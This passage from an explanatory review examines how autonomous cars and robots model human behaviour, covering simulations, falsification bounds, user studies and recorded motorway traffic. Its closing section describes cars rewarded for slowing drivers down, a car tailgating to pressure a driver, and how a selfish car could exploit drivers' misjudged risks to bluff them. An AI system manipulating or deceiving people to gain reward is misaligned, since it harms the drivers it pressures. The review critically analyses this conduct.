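In the revised version, the car has to merge in front of the driver. Both human models started with data from a driver alone on the road. They made nearly the same predictions but differed in how much those predictions changed with the car's plan. The network's prediction hardly changed, because the data didn't include the driver reacting to another car, so the car let the driver pass and merged behind. The planner-based model already contained a penalty for being close to another car, so it predicted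 that the driver would yield. With this model, the car merged in front before it had any data on how the driver responds to other cars.

The network matched the planner-based model only when the researchers supplied data from a car that already planned with the true driver model, and even then it needed more samples. Two other sources of data did not help. Recordings of the driver near a car at constant speed showed only mild reactions. When the car collected its own data, it never tried to merge in front, so it never observed the driver making room. The model-free method used several orders of magnitude more data and still did worse, partly because it also had to learn how the vehicles move.

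Choudhury and colleagues caution that the planner-based model might have got stuck in the same way if its weight on closeness had begun at zero and the recordings had contained no reactions.

### Eight kinds of wrong driver

The researchers then changed the simulated driver so that the planner assumption was false.

| Simulated driver | Departure from the assumed planner |
|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Does not react to cars in the blind spots |
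| Lane prediction | Swerves away as soon as the car angles slightly towards the driver's lane |
| Myopic | Plans only one step ahead |
| Non-isotropic distance | Minds a car ahead or behind more than one alongside |
| Bounded controls | Has half the assumed limits on acceleration and turning |
| Blind-spot protective | Dislikes having a car in the blind spots |
| Panicking | Drives slowly and stops at once if a car is less than two lengths behind |
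| Aggressive | Tries to stay in front of the autonomous car |

In the original version, the planner-based model was still better when data were scarce, despite its wrong assumption. It also stayed useful when it was wrong only about how the driver predicts the car's movements. But when the driver departed too far from the assumed planner, the network did better once it had enough data. An assumption about the driver reduces the data needed because it rules out most possible behaviour in advance, but if it also rules out the driver's real behaviour, more data cannot correct the error.

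The revised version reached a different result. The network caught up with the planner-based model on most of the modified drivers but did not overtake it. Choudhury and colleagues traced this to the car's own planner, which looked only a short way ahead and searched locally. Suppose that merging in front of the aggressive driver lowers the car's reward by 1 unit within its planning horizon and raises it by 3 units later. With an accurate human model, the car computes only the loss and stays behind. If the planner-based model wrongly predicts that the driver will brake, that error can offset the planner's short horizon. The car may compute a gain of half a unit, merge, and end up 2 units better off.

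The car's reward therefore measures how well the human model and the planner work together, not how good the model is by itself. The planner-based model might lose its advantage if the car had a longer horizon. A high reward also does not guarantee good driving, because the researchers' reward function counted the merge as a success even though the aggressive driver had not agreed to it.

Choudhury and colleagues also trained models on the original driver and tested them, without retraining, on the modified ones. The planner-based model generally kept more of its performance. But some of these tests were easy, because the myopic, limited and panicking drivers were slower than the original and so easier to merge in front of.

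### The smallest error that leads to a collision

Choudhury and colleagues picked their eight mistakes by hand. In *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars*, Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia (2019) used a program to search for the most damaging mistake of a given size, a method they call *falsification*.

Let $R_H$ be the driver's learned total reward and $R_H^\dagger$ the true one, which differs from $R_H$ by less than $d$ for every possible course of events. The true reward need not be a weighted sum of the designers' features. The program has to find the driver's actions that are worst for the car among all those that would be optimal under some reward within $d$ of the learned one.

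It cannot try every reward function, but it does not have to. Fix the car's plan, and let $u^*$ be the driver's best response according to the learned reward. The theorem states that the driver may take an action sequence $u$ exactly when

$$R_H(u) > R_H(u^*) - 2d$$

To see why the driver's choice must satisfy this condition, start from the fact that the driver picks $u$ because it has the highest true reward, so $R_H^\dagger(u) \ge R_H^\dagger(u^*)$. Each true reward is within $d$ of the learned one. Therefore

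$$R_H(u) > R_H^\dagger(u) - d \ge R_H^\dagger(u^*) - d > R_H(u^*) - 2d$$

The error counts twice because the learned reward may be too low for the sequence the driver takes and too high for the one the car predicted.

Conversely, any sequence $u$ that satisfies the condition is optimal for some permitted true reward. Suppose we add $d$ to the learned reward for $u$ and subtract $d$ from the learned reward for every other sequence. The reward for $u$ is then above $R_H(u^*) - d$, and no other sequence exceeds that value, so $u$ is the driver's best choice. Permitted changes must be less than $d$, but slightly smaller changes also work because the condition is a strict inequality.

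The worked example from earlier shows how much freedom this gives the driver. The human's learned reward is $-(h-2)^2 - (h-r)^2$, which simplifies to $-2h^2 - 8$ when the car brakes at $r = -2$ and is highest at $h = 0$. The condition becomes $2h^2 < 2d$, so the human may choose any acceleration between $-\sqrt{d}$ and $\sqrt{d}$. An error of 0.01 allows accelerations of up to 0.1, and an error of 0.25 allows up to 0.5, which would lower the car's reward from −2 to −3.25. Small errors in the reward allow fairly large changes in behaviour because the reward is almost flat near its peak.

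Sadigh and colleagues ran the search on two simulated manoeuvres in which the car was safe as long as the driver followed the learned reward. When the car changed lanes, an error of 0.025 made the encounter riskier, and collisions began at 0.11. When the car crossed an intersection, collisions began at 0.025. Each search took a quarter of a second on average.

These thresholds depend on the scale of the reward. The designers fit the weights under noisy rationality, where a sequence whose reward is $2d$ below the best is $e^{-2d}$ times as probable. If the tests kept that scale, the colliding sequence would be about 80% as probable as the best response in the lane change and 95% as probable at the intersection. Collisions would then be ordinary behaviour under the learned model, and the car would overlook them only because it plans with a single best response.

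The theorem is pessimistic. The second half of its proof uses a true reward that gives a bonus to one exact sequence of movements, and a real driver is unlikely to have such a reward. A collision within the bound is therefore possible but not probable. The search also assumes that the car's plan is fixed, but a car that replans might still get out of the way.

The true thresholds may be lower than those reported, because the program searches locally. Any collision it finds is a real counterexample, but a better search might find one at a smaller error. Sadigh and colleagues suspect that local optima caused the bumps in their results for the intersection.

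### Estimating the error from comparisons

Whether real errors reach these thresholds is a question about people. Sadigh and colleagues therefore asked a person to compare 100 pairs of trajectories. Write the true reward of a trajectory as the learned reward plus an error $e$. If the person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, then

$$e_A - e_B > R_H(B) - R_H(A)$$

Suppose the learned reward of B is 0.3 higher than that of A. If the person prefers A, the difference between the errors must be more than 0.3, and if the person prefers B, it must be less than 0.3. Each answer therefore shows whether one error difference is above or below a known number.

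The program sorts the answers by these numbers and estimates the probability that an error difference lies below each of them. Because this probability cannot fall as the number rises, the program averages neighbouring answers that break that order. For example, if the difference was below 0.1 in one comparison and above 0.2 in the next, both points get a probability of one half. The designers then choose $2d$ so that an error difference seldom exceeds it.

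They settled on $d = 0.1$. At this value the lane change just passes and the intersection fails by a wide margin. They give 0.74 as the confidence level, although the symbol they use for it stands for the tolerated error in their notation. Even if 0.74 is the confidence level, error differences could exceed the bound in about a quarter of comparisons, so the lane change passed only a weak test.

The estimate also does not provide the bound the theorem requires, which must hold for every trajectory. The comparisons describe typical pairs, while the search looks for an atypical trajectory. The method assumes that errors are independent, although two similar trajectories probably share the same error. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that what people prefer in a comparison may differ from what they do when driving. If a driver has not noticed the car, their actions may have a learned reward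 too far below the maximum for a small $d$ to cover.

### Drivers who try to influence the car

Falsification changes the driver's reward, but the driver still responds to a car whose plan is settled. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* objects that this makes the human "a pure *follower*". Such a model cannot represent a driver who speeds up to discourage a merge.

The paper's remedy has two layers. The upper layer plans five seconds ahead in half-second steps. At each step the car acts, the human responds to that action with noisy rationality, and both choose again from the new state. The human still moves second within a step, but needs to know only the car's present action and can influence its later actions.

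A program solves this game backwards. It computes what each side would do at the last step from every possible state, uses the results to work out the step before, and repeats this until it reaches the present. The full description of both vehicles has eight numbers, which is too many for this method. A simplified version uses three: the distance between the vehicles along the road, their relative speed, and the car's sideways position. This gives a grid of about 74,000 states. A second version adds the human's sideways position and has about 227,000 states on a coarser grid.

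The program stores the value of each state to the car in a table. The lower layer plans half a second ahead with realistic vehicle dynamics and adds the stored value of the state in which its plan ends:

$$\text{total reward} = r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_M + V(x_M)$$

Here $r_t$ is the car's reward at step $t$, and $V(x_M)$ is the stored value of the final state. A lane change that lowers the reward in the first half second can now be worthwhile, because the table accounts for later rewards.

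The lower layer alone failed at two of the three simulated manoeuvres, but with the table the car completed both. When the car started behind the human in the same lane, the version that assumed the human would stay in lane went round on the right, reaching almost 40 metres per second, about 5 above its target speed. The version that allowed for the human to change lanes began by driving up close behind to press the human to move over, and went round only if that failed.

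A planner with a better model of the human can evidently still tailgate. The researchers rewarded the car for being ahead of the human and in the left lane, and the paper attributes aggressiveness to such design choices rather than to the game.

The researchers also tested whether the table helps only because it extends the horizon. They gave the lower layer a two-second horizon and three different starting points for its search, but the car still failed to overtake. It braked abruptly behind a human who kept to a slow 24 metres per second, and it stayed behind. At every step the lower layer predicted that the human was about to accelerate as hard as possible, which only a model in which the human accommodates the car would keep predicting.

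The paper concludes that the human's assumed role matters more than the horizon, but the test does not separate their effects well, because two seconds is still much shorter than five. The extended planner also failed when the simulated human knew its plan, so a false assumption about the human's knowledge cannot explain that failure.

When the lower layer again used the slope of the human's response, the car in the harder merge moved across before it had passed the human, and the two collided. The paper attributes the collision to the assumption that the human foresees the car's plan. But the simulated human correctly anticipated the car's movements for the next half second, the full length of the lower layer's plan, so the collision may have had another cause. All of these results come from one simulated human on a two-lane road.

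### Lowering confidence in the model

The car's behaviour also depended on how reliable the upper layer assumed the human to be. Noisy rationality can include a coefficient $\beta$ that multiplies every reward:

$$P(u) \propto e^{\beta Q(u)}$$

Here $Q$ is the reward for an action plus the highest total reward that can follow it. The car overtook the human at $\beta = 1$, but stayed behind when $\beta$ was below 0.3 because the human was too unpredictable.

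In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) let a robot adjust $\beta$ as it operates. They treat $\beta$ as a measure of how well the model currently describes the person, whereas it is usually interpreted as a measure of how rational the person is. Someone who steps round a puddle that the robot has not detected is perfectly rational, but the model predicts their path badly.

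The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values of $\beta$ and updates them with Bayes' rule after every action. In the narrow gap from the first section, braking has a reward of −2 and keeping speed −3. If $\beta$ is equally likely to be 5 or 0.1, the predicted probability of braking is 76%. If the driver keeps speed, the probability that $\beta$ is 5 drops from 50% to 1.4%, and the predicted probability of braking in the next such situation is only 53%. If the driver had braked, the probability that $\beta$ is 5 would have risen only to 65%, so a clearly surprising action changes the estimate much more than an expected one. The robot also gradually discounts old observations, so it can regain confidence later.

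Fisac and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-rotor drone that had to cross a room without coming too close to a walking person. The person's path came from one of 48 recorded walks by 16 people, so it was real but could not change in response to the drone. The planner rejected any path if the chance of collision exceeded 1% at any single moment. Checking each moment separately understates the risk of the whole path, which the researchers accept because the drone keeps replanning.

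They compared the adaptive robot with two others, whose confidence in their model was fixed high ($\beta = 10$) or low ($\beta = 0.05$). When people walked straight to a goal known to the robot, all three did about equally well. When people walked round a coffee spill missing from the robot's map, the adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance, while the other two came closer. The adaptive robot also reached its goal sooner. When people headed for an unknown goal, all three kept similar distances, and the adaptive robot was several seconds faster.

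This remedy would not work in the 2016 controller as it stands. Multiplying the driver's reward by any positive number leaves the best response unchanged, so a planner that uses only the best response would drive the same way at every level of confidence. The car would have to plan with probabilities instead.

Lower confidence also makes a prediction vaguer without making it more accurate. As $\beta$ approaches zero, every action becomes equally probable, including swerving off the road for no reason. Confidence drops only after the person does something unexpected, so a car's confidence in its model of a distracted driver may stay high until the car starts to merge.

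### When a known bias helps

A designer who knows why people depart from the model can predict their behaviour more precisely than one who treats every departure as noise. Chan and colleagues found that such a designer may even learn more about the reward from these people than from an optimal planner.

Suppose braking earns either 1 or 2 units more reward than keeping speed. An optimal planner brakes every time in both cases, so we cannot tell from recordings which is true. A noisily rational driver brakes 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 88% if it is 2, so we can tell the cases apart after observing enough merges. Chan and colleagues prove that in some situations optimal behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while biased behaviour reveals as much as any behaviour could.

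Short-sightedness can have the same effect. In one driving scene, a driver who plans far ahead behaves the same way whether or not they like speed. A short-sighted driver starts to pass on the right if they like speed, but merges and stays in lane if they don't.

To test this more widely, they generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. They simulated eight kinds of departure from optimal planning, including noise, short-sightedness, optimism, and overestimating one's control over chance events. They calculated the probability of each reward function exactly, so a poor result would come from uninformative behaviour rather than a poor search.

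Seven of the eight biases made the reward easier to infer than optimal planning did, at one or more strengths. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses. Optimism gave the best result when the recordings were 30 steps long. But many strengths of bias made inference harder, especially extreme ones, and nobody can choose how biased a real driver is. The result therefore shows that biased behaviour can make the reward easier to infer, but not that people's actual biases do.

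The benefit also depends on using the right model. When Chan and colleagues treated systematically biased humans as noisily rational, inferring their rewards could be worse than making no inference at all. They scored each inference by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower scores are better. With 64 equally likely rewards, a program that ignores the recordings scores $\ln 64 \approx 4.2$. A program that misreads a bias and gives the true reward a probability of one in a thousand scores 6.9. This measure penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and such mistakes would also be harmful if a car acted on them.

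Assuming the right kind of bias, even with the wrong strength, gave better inferences than assuming noisy rationality. For short-sighted drivers, a rough guess at the planning horizon could therefore improve inferences more than carefully tuning the noise level. This assumes that one bias dominates and that the designer has identified it, but Chan and colleagues note that real people have a mixture of biases, some still undiscovered.

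## Experiments with human participants

Simulated drivers make only the mistakes that researchers program into them. To find out how people behave, researchers have asked participants to drive, answer surveys and play games alongside machines that plan using a model of human behaviour.

### Moving drivers in a chosen direction

*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* combines two papers from 2016, each with its own user study. In one study, ten licensed drivers with at least two years' experience drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, while the 2016 controller drove another car. Sadigh and colleagues used three of the scenarios described earlier, in which the car tries to slow the driver down, move them to one side, or get them to cross an intersection first. For comparison, the participants also encountered a car with only the basic reward for going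 fast and avoiding collisions.

The car achieved all three effects. On the highway, participants slowed down when the car merged in front of them, whereas they kept speeding up next to the comparison car. They also moved left or right as the car had planned, and more of them went first at the intersection. All these differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). However, the analysis drew on many trials by the same ten people, so it is good evidence that these ten reacted to the car but weaker evidence about drivers in general.

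The study also provides little evidence about whether the human model was good, because the two cars differed in their goals. A car with no human model, only a rule to pull in front of anyone it should slow down, would probably have slowed the participants too. Dragan describes the comparison car as treating people as obstacles, but the researchers tested the hypothesis that the car's reward affects how people drive. Testing the human model would require two cars with the same goal and different models.

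The researchers also plotted what a driver who matched the model perfectly would have done. Real participants changed their driving in the predicted direction but did not follow the predicted path. The difference matters in a tight merge. Suppose the model predicts that a driver will brake at 4 m/s² as soon as the car moves over. After two seconds, the driver would be 8 metres further back than at constant speed. A real driver who takes one second to react and then brakes just as hard would be only 2 metres further back. Both responses would pass a test of direction, but the real gap would be 6 metres shorter than the car planned for.

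Replanning can make up for some wrong predictions. In an online study that Dragan reports, 234 people each worked with a simulated robot to visit a set of targets as quickly as possible. The robot assumed that the person would follow the best joint plan. Teams finished significantly faster when the robot replanned after every target than when it kept to its original plan. They did better still when the robot also inferred which target the person was heading for. A wrong prediction in this game only wastes time, but a car that has already moved into a gap may not have time to replan.

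### Provoking drivers to learn their style

The other 2016 study tested whether a car can tell attentive drivers from distracted ones by provoking them. Eight licensed drivers aged 21 to 26 used the same simulator. In some trials they had to watch the road and avoid collisions, and in others they played a game on a mobile phone. One version of the car nudged, braked or inched forward to provoke a reaction, as in the simulations described earlier. The other updated its estimate only from what happened during ordinary driving.

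The car's average estimate of the probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for drivers playing the game. The provoking car's estimates were more accurate than the passive car's for both groups. Attentive drivers kept their distance from a car that nudged in or braked, and tended to let it go first at the intersection, while distracted drivers reacted less. With the passive car, the two groups drove similarly.

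The car only had to decide which of two models fitted better, and it could do this even if both were wrong. It modelled a distracted driver as someone who cares less about collisions. People playing a game on a phone presumably care as much as anyone else, but do not notice the danger. When they look up, they may brake much harder than the model predicts.

The car usually became more careful once it had identified a distracted driver. It moved back into its own lane, braked less, or backed away from the intersection. But it had to provoke drivers to find out whether they were distracted, which is most dangerous when they aren't looking. The ordinary driving reward did not always keep the car safe, and in some cases the car came dangerously close to the other vehicle or collided with it.

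A simulator lets researchers stage such encounters repeatedly without hurting anyone. It can show whether people react to a movement and how their reactions change when only the car's behaviour changes, but not how much room they would leave if a crash could injure them. They might take more risks on a screen, or give way more readily because they want to be helpful. A view from above also shows them vehicles that a real driver could miss in a blind spot. This makes participants more like the modelled driver, who knows where every car is, so the model probably looks better than it would on a road.

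### Selfish and considerate merging

*Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* also used a view from above, with a keyboard for steering. It recruited 21 people and kept the 19 who had a driving licence. Each participant's car started next to an autonomous car, both at about 15 metres per second, and the two had to swap lanes within 100 or 200 metres. Participants did not know that software was driving the other car.

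The researchers varied the selfishness factor from 0, where the car plans only for the person, to 1, where it plans only for itself. Over 325 recorded trials, the participant or the car failed to change lanes in time at the following rates.

| Selfishness | Person failed | Car failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 52.2% |
| 0.2 | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| 0.4 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.6 | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| 0.8 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
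| 1 | 8.3% | 6.7% |

Both did best at 0.6, but with roughly 54 trials per setting, the difference between the car's failure rates at 0.6 and 1 amounts to two or three trials. The merge times are firmer evidence. Participants merged significantly faster at 0.6 than at 1 (p < 0.05), and the car did at least as well at 0.4 and 0.6 as when it was entirely selfish.

According to the paper, a car can gain by giving less weight to its own reward because a selfish car predicts the human's behaviour badly. The selfish car's model assumes that the human also plans for the car's benefit, so the car has to keep replanning when the human does something else. This explanation may be right, but the experiment cannot confirm it, because the selfishness factor sets both the car's goal and its prediction of the human. A car with a selfish goal and a better prediction might have done just as well.

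The paper argues that the 2016 controller would make the same plans as the fully selfish car in this task. The car's reward depends on the human only through collisions, and a driver who takes the car's plan as given will always get out of the way if possible. The car can therefore choose whichever plan gives it the most reward, as long as the driver can avoid a crash. However, the researchers did not run the 2016 controller or learn the driver's reward from data.

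At a selfishness of 0, the car's reward did not depend on which lane it ended up in, and the car often steered back and forth. Participants rated it the least considerate of all six versions, although it planned entirely for their benefit. Among the other versions, ratings of considerateness fell as selfishness rose. The researchers suggest that people call a driver considerate only if the driver seems to act rationally. Participants' answers about whether the car drove safely showed no clear trend, and the researchers suspect that safety is hard to judge from above.

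### Small risks at a yellow light

All these cars use a model in which people prefer the option with the highest reward. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) consider choices with uncertain outcomes, where many people prefer an option that is worse on average. For example, people tend to take $100 for certain over an 80% chance of $130, although the gamble is worth $104 on average.

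Noisy rationality cannot represent this preference, because at any level of noise it makes the option with the higher expected reward at least as probable as the other. If most people choose the option with the lower expected reward, the model's closest prediction gives each option a probability of 50%.

Kwon and colleagues therefore use *cumulative prospect theory*, a model from behavioural economics that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. It changes both the rewards and the probabilities before combining them. A gain of size $x$ counts as $x^{\alpha}$, and a loss of size $x$ counts as $-\lambda x^{\beta}$.

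If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are below 1, a given difference matters less between large amounts than between small ones. If $\lambda$ is above 1, losses matter more than gains of the same size. The probability $p$ of a gain becomes

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

and the probability of a loss changes in the same way, with $\delta$ in place of $\gamma$. When these numbers are below 1, small probabilities count for more than they should and large ones for less. If an action has several possible gains or losses, the formula applies to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of losing at least a certain amount. Kwon and colleagues then rescale the results to add up to 1, multiply each by its changed reward, and add them up. The sum replaces the expected reward in the usual formula for noisy rationality:

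$$P(a) \propto e^{\theta R^{CPT}(a)}$$

Here $\theta$ sets how reliably the person picks the action with the higher value.

Suppose a driver approaches a yellow light. If the driver accelerates, there is a 5% chance that the light turns red first and the driver gets a $500 ticket. If the driver stops, they miss an appointment, which costs $35. Accelerating costs only $25 on average, so with $\theta = 0.1$ per dollar, noisy rationality predicts that 27% of drivers stop.

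With $\gamma$ and $\delta$ set to 0.7 and the rewards unchanged, the 5% risk counts as about 11%, so accelerating seems to cost $56 and the predicted share of drivers who stop rises to 90%. If the light turns red 95% of the time, both models predict that almost everyone stops. Changing the rewards can have the opposite effect. With $\beta = 0.88$, the $500 ticket shrinks more than the $35 cost does, and the predicted share of drivers who stop at the light with the 5% risk is only 60%.

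Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people online what they would do in a similar situation. Participants imagined returning a rental car, knowing they would get a $500 ticket if they ran the red light and a fine if they returned the car late. They were given the exact probability of a red light, a record of what had happened to 380 earlier cars, or no figure. Some questions had an eight-second time limit. In every condition most people chose to stop, even when the chance of a red light was 5% and accelerating was better on average.

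The researchers measured the logarithm of each model's KL divergence from the participants' choices. The risk-aware model fit the choices better, with an average of −5.7 compared with −3.3 for noisy rationality, which correspond to divergences of about 0.003 and 0.04. Its whole advantage came from the light that rarely turned red, as the two models did equally well at the other light, where most people made the better choice.

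Participants tended to be too cautious. Yet Kwon and colleagues introduce the model with a driver who speeds through a yellow light when stopping would be better, an example also used in the Stanford AI Lab's post about the study. The researchers simulated such drivers and found that the risk-aware model could also fit them. This flexibility makes a close fit less impressive. The model has six adjustable parameters, compared with one for noisy rationality, and in each condition it only has to match the percentage of people who stop. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that it could overfit when data are scarce.

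A different reward could explain the same answers. Suppose running a red light feels as bad to a driver as losing another $630, because it is dangerous or wrong. Accelerating is then as bad as losing about $56 on average, and noisy rationality predicts that 90% of such drivers stop, even if they don't distort the probabilities. The survey measured what people said they would do in an imagined situation, so its results don't distinguish a driver who overestimates a risk from one who dislikes running red lights.

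### Helping a robot stack cups

The points in the cup-stacking study make this alternative less plausible. A person and a robot arm built a tower together. A stable tower earned 20 points, while an unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. In an online survey of 50 people, 84% preferred the stable tower. A model that gave each tower a 50% chance of being chosen would have a log divergence of about −1.4 from these choices. Noisy rationality scored −1.3, so even its best fit was close to chance. The risk-aware model scored −8.7, but the researchers had fitted it to the same choices.

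The next experiment tested whether the better prediction helps the robot. Ten people practised with the arm and then built one tower with each version. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. The arm that modelled people as noisily rational predicted the unstable tower, so it often reached for a cup that the person wanted and had to change course. With the risk-aware arm, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. They also rated it as more efficient, though their preference for working with it fell just short of statistical significance.

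In a further experiment, 17 people played two maze games. The researchers fitted both models to each person's moves in one maze and used them to predict that person's moves in the other. The risk-aware model predicted significantly better. Twelve players chose a 5% chance of 25 points over a certain 2 points. But 15 players avoided a route with a 5% chance of losing 10 points, although it was worth more on average than the alternative. Giving too much weight to small probabilities explains both choices, because it makes an unlikely prize more attractive and an unlikely loss more frightening.

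The 2016 controller could not use this correction without a larger change. Its modelled driver already knows what the car will do, and nothing in the simulated world happens by chance, so the driver has no small probabilities to misjudge.

### Good decisions based on wrong beliefs

People can also choose badly because they are wrong about what their actions will do. Suppose a driver travelling at 20 metres per second believes the brakes can slow the car by 6 m/s², but the road is wet and they can slow it by only 4. The driver expects to stop in 33 metres, so starts braking 33 metres before a stop line. Stopping takes 50 metres, and the car ends up 17 metres past the line. If our model assumes the driver knew how well the brakes would work, we might infer that the driver does not care about the line, even though the driver was trying to stop there.

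Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, treat such actions as nearly optimal under the person's own beliefs. They keep noisy rationality, but compute the value of each action using the dynamics the person believes in:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

$T$ is the person's belief about which state $s'$ follows when they take action $a$ in state $s$. $V(s')$ is the value of continuing from $s'$, and $\gamma$ is now the discount factor. Inverse reinforcement learning normally fixes $T$ at the true dynamics and infers the reward $R$. Reddy and colleagues instead use tasks whose reward they know and look for the $T$ that makes the person's actions most probable.

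Inferring a player's beliefs from their actions works badly with a single task. If the player is always trying to reach the same landing site, a belief that all actions lead there would explain every action. The researchers therefore use several tasks with different goals, so that the same beliefs must explain actions aimed at different places. They can also restrict the beliefs to outcomes that are possible in the real system.

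In a test of the method, 12 people played Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game described earlier, with nine possible landing sites. Players acted as if gravity were weaker than it was and often crashed. According to the program's results, their actions made more sense in a slower version of the game, where forces are smaller.

The program then helped the players by using this model to predict the state they expected each action to produce, and carrying out whichever real action came closest to producing it. It did this without needing information about where the player wanted to land. With help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often, and both differences were highly statistically significant. Their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

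Better results with assistance do not prove that the players held these beliefs. The assistance also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, and a slower game is easier for anyone with slow reactions. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people might know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full problem is too hard. Both explanations fit the players' actions. Practice could correct a mistaken belief, but it might do little for someone who can't plan fast enough.

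The method also assumes that a person's beliefs stay the same, which is more reasonable for a practised player than for someone still learning. In the continuous tasks, it worked with at most seven parameters describing the dynamics, and it requires tasks with known rewards. A self-driving car would have to infer both the reward and the beliefs of an unfamiliar driver from a few seconds of driving.

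### Meeting the same car again

In most of these studies, the human model stays fixed however often a person meets the machine. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens as people gain experience. The study's autonomous car planned with the best-response model and had a reward for slowing the human driver down. Each participant met the car 36 times, split equally between a highway, an intersection and a roundabout.

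Forty-five online participants watched the start of each encounter and then chose whether to yield or try to pass. Another ten drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They first practised without the autonomous car until they reached expert scores, so learning to handle the simulator is unlikely to explain the results.

The car influenced people much less after repeated encounters. Online participants chose to pass significantly more often in the last encounters than in the first. The change was clear on the highway and at the intersection, but not at the roundabout, where people had rarely yielded to begin with. Drivers in the simulator got significantly further along the road by the end in all three settings.

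Participants earned points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions, and the car assumed that they were maximising this score, so a badly learned reward is unlikely to explain the results. The experiment contradicts the assumption that people respond to the same manoeuvre in the same way every time, but it does not show that they stopped pursuing rewards. A driver may refuse to yield now so that the car stops cutting in later, or may have learned that the car avoids crashes. Both would make sense for a planner that considers more than one encounter.

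Still, this car had no destination and was rewarded only for slowing people down. Drivers might adapt differently to a car that occasionally merges to reach an exit.

Sagheb and colleagues propose a human model that can change:

$$a_H^t = \pi_H(s^t, z^t)$$

$$z^{t+1} = g_s(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, z^t, \phi^t)$$

$$\phi^{t+1} = g_l(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, \phi^t)$$

The human driver's action $a_H$ depends on the traffic situation $s$ and on a hidden strategy $z$, such as driving defensively or aggressively. The variable $\phi$ describes how the strategy changes in response to what both cars do. Because $\phi$ can change too, the model can represent a driver who used to become more cautious after being cut off but now becomes more aggressive. The autonomous car keeps probabilities for $z$ and $\phi$ and plans for their future values as well as for the present encounter.

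This gives even a car that optimises only its own reward a reason to cut in less often. Suppose defensive drivers yield 80% of the time and aggressive ones 20%, and that each time the car cuts in, a defensive driver has a 10% chance of becoming aggressive. If the car cuts in at all of its first 12 encounters with a defensive driver, the probability that this driver yields next time falls to 37%, compared with 64% if it cuts in at only three of them. A fixed model of the driver would still predict 80% in both cases.

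In two further studies, 11 people interacted with a drone and 20 drove alongside an autonomous car in a simulator. Sagheb and colleagues report that, over more than 25 encounters, machines using the new framework kept their influence on participants better than those using existing methods.

### Influence and manipulation

It is concerning that a car can keep influencing people who are trying to resist it. Sagheb and colleagues define a robot's behaviour as influential if it makes the person act differently and earns the robot more reward. This definition leaves out what the person wants or knows, and it covers both a car that backs up to let someone cross an intersection and one that cuts someone off so that they have to brake. The researchers describe the change in the person's actions as "manipulating the human's behavior" and warn that cars that repeatedly merge in front of people may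 make those people more aggressive.

One reply is that cars cannot avoid influencing people. Sagheb and colleagues point out that even a car that always yields changes behaviour, because people learn to drive aggressively around it. Dragan adds that cars that treat people as obstacles may never manage to merge, or may get stuck at four-way stops. Human drivers also inch forward at junctions to see whether others will let them through. These are good reasons to predict how people will respond, but they do not justify rewarding a car for slowing someone down.

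Influence can also benefit the person. The robot arm described earlier held out a mug so that the person did not have to change grip later. In one of Sadigh's simulations, a car slowed down and moved aside to find out whether a driver intended to merge. This let the driver merge sooner, even though the car was not rewarded for helping. Both machines chose their actions by predicting how the person would respond, just as the car that cuts in does. The cases differ in what the machine is rewarded for and how pursuing that reward affects the person, so a courtesy term or a lower selfishness factor addresses part of the concern.

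Dragan also wants robots to make their intentions clear. Her group designed planners that choose movements whose beginning makes the rest easy to predict, even if another plan would be more efficient. In their studies, people seemed to find it easier to coordinate with such robots. But while a driver who can tell early that a car is going to cut in is less surprised and has more time to react, the driver still has no choice about braking.

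People can protect themselves somewhat by adapting, as the drivers who stopped yielding did. Adapting protects them less from a car they meet only once, and a car that predicts how people adapt could weaken this protection further.

The type of human model also affects what a car can do to people. The 2016 controller models a driver who knows the car's plan and responds in their own interest. The car can pressure this driver by removing better options, but it cannot plan to deceive them. A model that includes people's mistakes makes deception possible. Kwon and colleagues used such a model to keep a robot arm out of people's way, and Reddy and colleagues used one to carry out what players intended. A car with a selfish reward could use the same kind of model to bluff. If the car creates a 5% risk of a collision and the driver reacts as if the risk were 11%, the driver may give way when an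 optimal planner would keep going.

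## Comparisons with recorded traffic

Drivers on a real road have more at stake than participants in a simulator, and those filmed by a drone usually don't know that anyone is studying them. But researchers can't rerun a recorded merge with one car moved over by a metre. They can check a model directly against what a driver did, but they have only indirect evidence of how the driver would have reacted in a different situation.

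Siebinga and colleagues used recordings to test the driver model behind the 2016 controller, which they rebuilt from *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*. They argue that designers of *interaction-aware controllers*, which plan around people's reactions to the car, had skipped checking their human models against recorded traffic. The designers had demonstrated these controllers either with simulated drivers, many of them never compared with real ones, or with people steering a car on a screen. An unproven controller may be too dangerous to try on a road, but checking its human model against recordings is inexpensive and puts nobody at risk.

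### Fitting the model to motorway drivers

The recordings come from HighD, a dataset filmed by drones at six locations over German motorways. The average stretch of road is 416 metres long, and a vehicle stays in view for about 14 seconds. From 57 of the 60 recordings, Siebinga and colleagues extracted all 5,581 cases in which a driver made a single lane change to the left. They left out changes to the right because German drivers have to use the rightmost lane when it is free, and the model has no feature for that rule.

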